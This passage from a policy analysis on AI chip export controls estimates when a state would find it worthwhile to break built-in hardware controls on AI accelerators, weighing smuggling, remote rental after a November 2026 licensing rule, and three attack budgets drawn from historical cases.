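Smuggling is an alternative to breaking the controls only while sellers can still find up-to-date chips without them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would displace other chips in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work on them. After that, most smuggled chips would be governed, and a state would have to break the controls to use them.

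Legal purchases could also reduce the need for an attack. In January 2026, the United States began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit the export of up to a million chips. The remaining source of chips is China's own limited production.

### Renting abroad after November 2026

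A Chinese company can also rent time on advanced chips in a foreign data centre. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 can be rented commercially. Renting one chip continuously for three years at an illustrative $2 per hour would cost about $53,000, including electricity and the building.

The US government restricted this route on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s,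 at about 15,800 units each. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, a 90-day window, to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

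Small customers can still rent, but a state that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s without licences would have to spread its work over more than 130 unconnected data centres, which would be useless for training one large model. The bureau is taking comments until January and could change the threshold. Renting was never a complete substitute, because a foreign provider can cut off a customer and may learn what it is doing. A military programme would probably pay extra to avoid both risks.

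If a state can no longer smuggle chips or rent computing power, computing power becomes scarcer for it, and the maximum it would pay to break a governed chip rises. A government that tightens export controls may therefore need stronger chip protections than before.

### When breaking the controls pays

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a state already holds N locked chips. Finding a way to unlock them costs F once, and applying it costs c for each chip. The state could instead get the same computing power elsewhere for *a* per chip. If the attack is sure to work and takes as long as the alternative, breaking the controls pays when

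F/N + c < *a*

The first term is each chip's share of the one-time cost. The table sets F at $1 billion, RAND's top budget, and *a* at $40,000.

| Chips (N) | Share of one-time cost (F/N) | Breaking pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | No value works |
| 25,000 | $40,000 | No value works |
| 50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $39,000 |

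With 10,000 chips, each chip's share of the one-time cost exceeds the cost of the alternative, so the attack would lose money even if unlocking each chip were free. With 100,000 chips, the state could spend up to $30,000 unlocking each one and still save money.

An attack is less attractive if the state must first buy the locked chips or if the attack might fail. Buying 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would bring the total to $40,000 per chip before any unlocking, which leaves nothing for c. If the chance of finding a method is one in two, the state should count the one-time cost as $2 billion, and the limit on c for 100,000 chips falls from $30,000 to $20,000.

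By the same inequality, a state should spend at most N multiplied by *a* in total. That limit is $4 billion for 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, and $400 million for 10,000.

### Urgency and missing alternatives

The price of the alternative can change the result even if the chips and their protection stay the same. If *a* rises from $40,000 to $170,000, the top asking price for smuggled chips in November 2026, breaking 10,000 chips pays as long as *c* is below $70,000. The ceiling for that batch rises from $400 million to $1.7 billion.

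Urgency raises the effective price of the alternative. Suppose having each chip a year earlier is worth $40,000 to the state, and the alternative would arrive two years later than the unlocked chips. The delay adds $80,000 per chip, bringing the alternative's effective cost to $120,000. Breaking 10,000 chips then pays if *c* is below $20,000. But if the attack takes a year longer than the alternative, the state should instead subtract $40,000 from the alternative's original price, which brings *a* down to zero and makes an attack not worthwhile for any batch size.

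If there is no alternative, *a* is the computing power's full value to the state. Outsiders cannot infer that value from market prices, and it could be very high in a war or crisis. The historical record is most useful in this case because it includes governments that paid large sums for something they could not get any other way.

### Three budgets

The cases support three budgets for a single attack, in 2026 dollars. Each covers finding a method and applying it, but not the price of the chips.

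| Budget | Amount | Cases behind it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $20–200 million | The VPK's chip tester ($22–43 million); Libya's centrifuge purchases (about $180 million) | The state has cheap alternatives or gives the attack ordinary priority |
| Middle | $1–3 billion | RAND's top class; Pakistan's first weapon; the low estimate for China's EUV copy | The state wants about 100,000 chips and alternatives are costly or restricted |
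| High | $6–28 billion | The high estimate for China's EUV copy; Iraq's nuclear programme; the Manhattan Project | Leaders think survival is at stake, or one method would unlock several hundred thousand chips |

The middle budget has the best support because it draws on expert judgement about a single operation and on two cases in which a state pursued technology that others were withholding. It is also below the $4 billion ceiling for 100,000 chips in the example. Its main weakness is that neither case was an attack on a protected device, and the Chinese figure is a rough estimate for an unfinished project.

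Relying on the low budget would be dangerous against a determined state, because the chip tester had a lower priority than some other Soviet requirements and Libya never got a working enrichment plant for its money. The low budget is a reasonable assumption for a small batch of chips when the state can easily get others.

The high budget relies on weaker comparisons, because Iraq and the United States spent most of their money building plants. At $40,000 per chip, spending $28 billion also makes sense only if it unlocks at least 700,000 chips. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If all of those chips had carried the same control and one method could unlock them all, a state could have justified spending at most about $26 billion.

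Designers can lower that ceiling by reducing the number of chips each method unlocks. Petrie proposes putting several different security designs in each chip and using separate authorisation keys for different batches. If each method worked on only 10,000 chips, a state with 660,000 would have to pay for up to 66 methods to unlock them all. At $40,000 per chip, it should spend no more than $400 million on each method.
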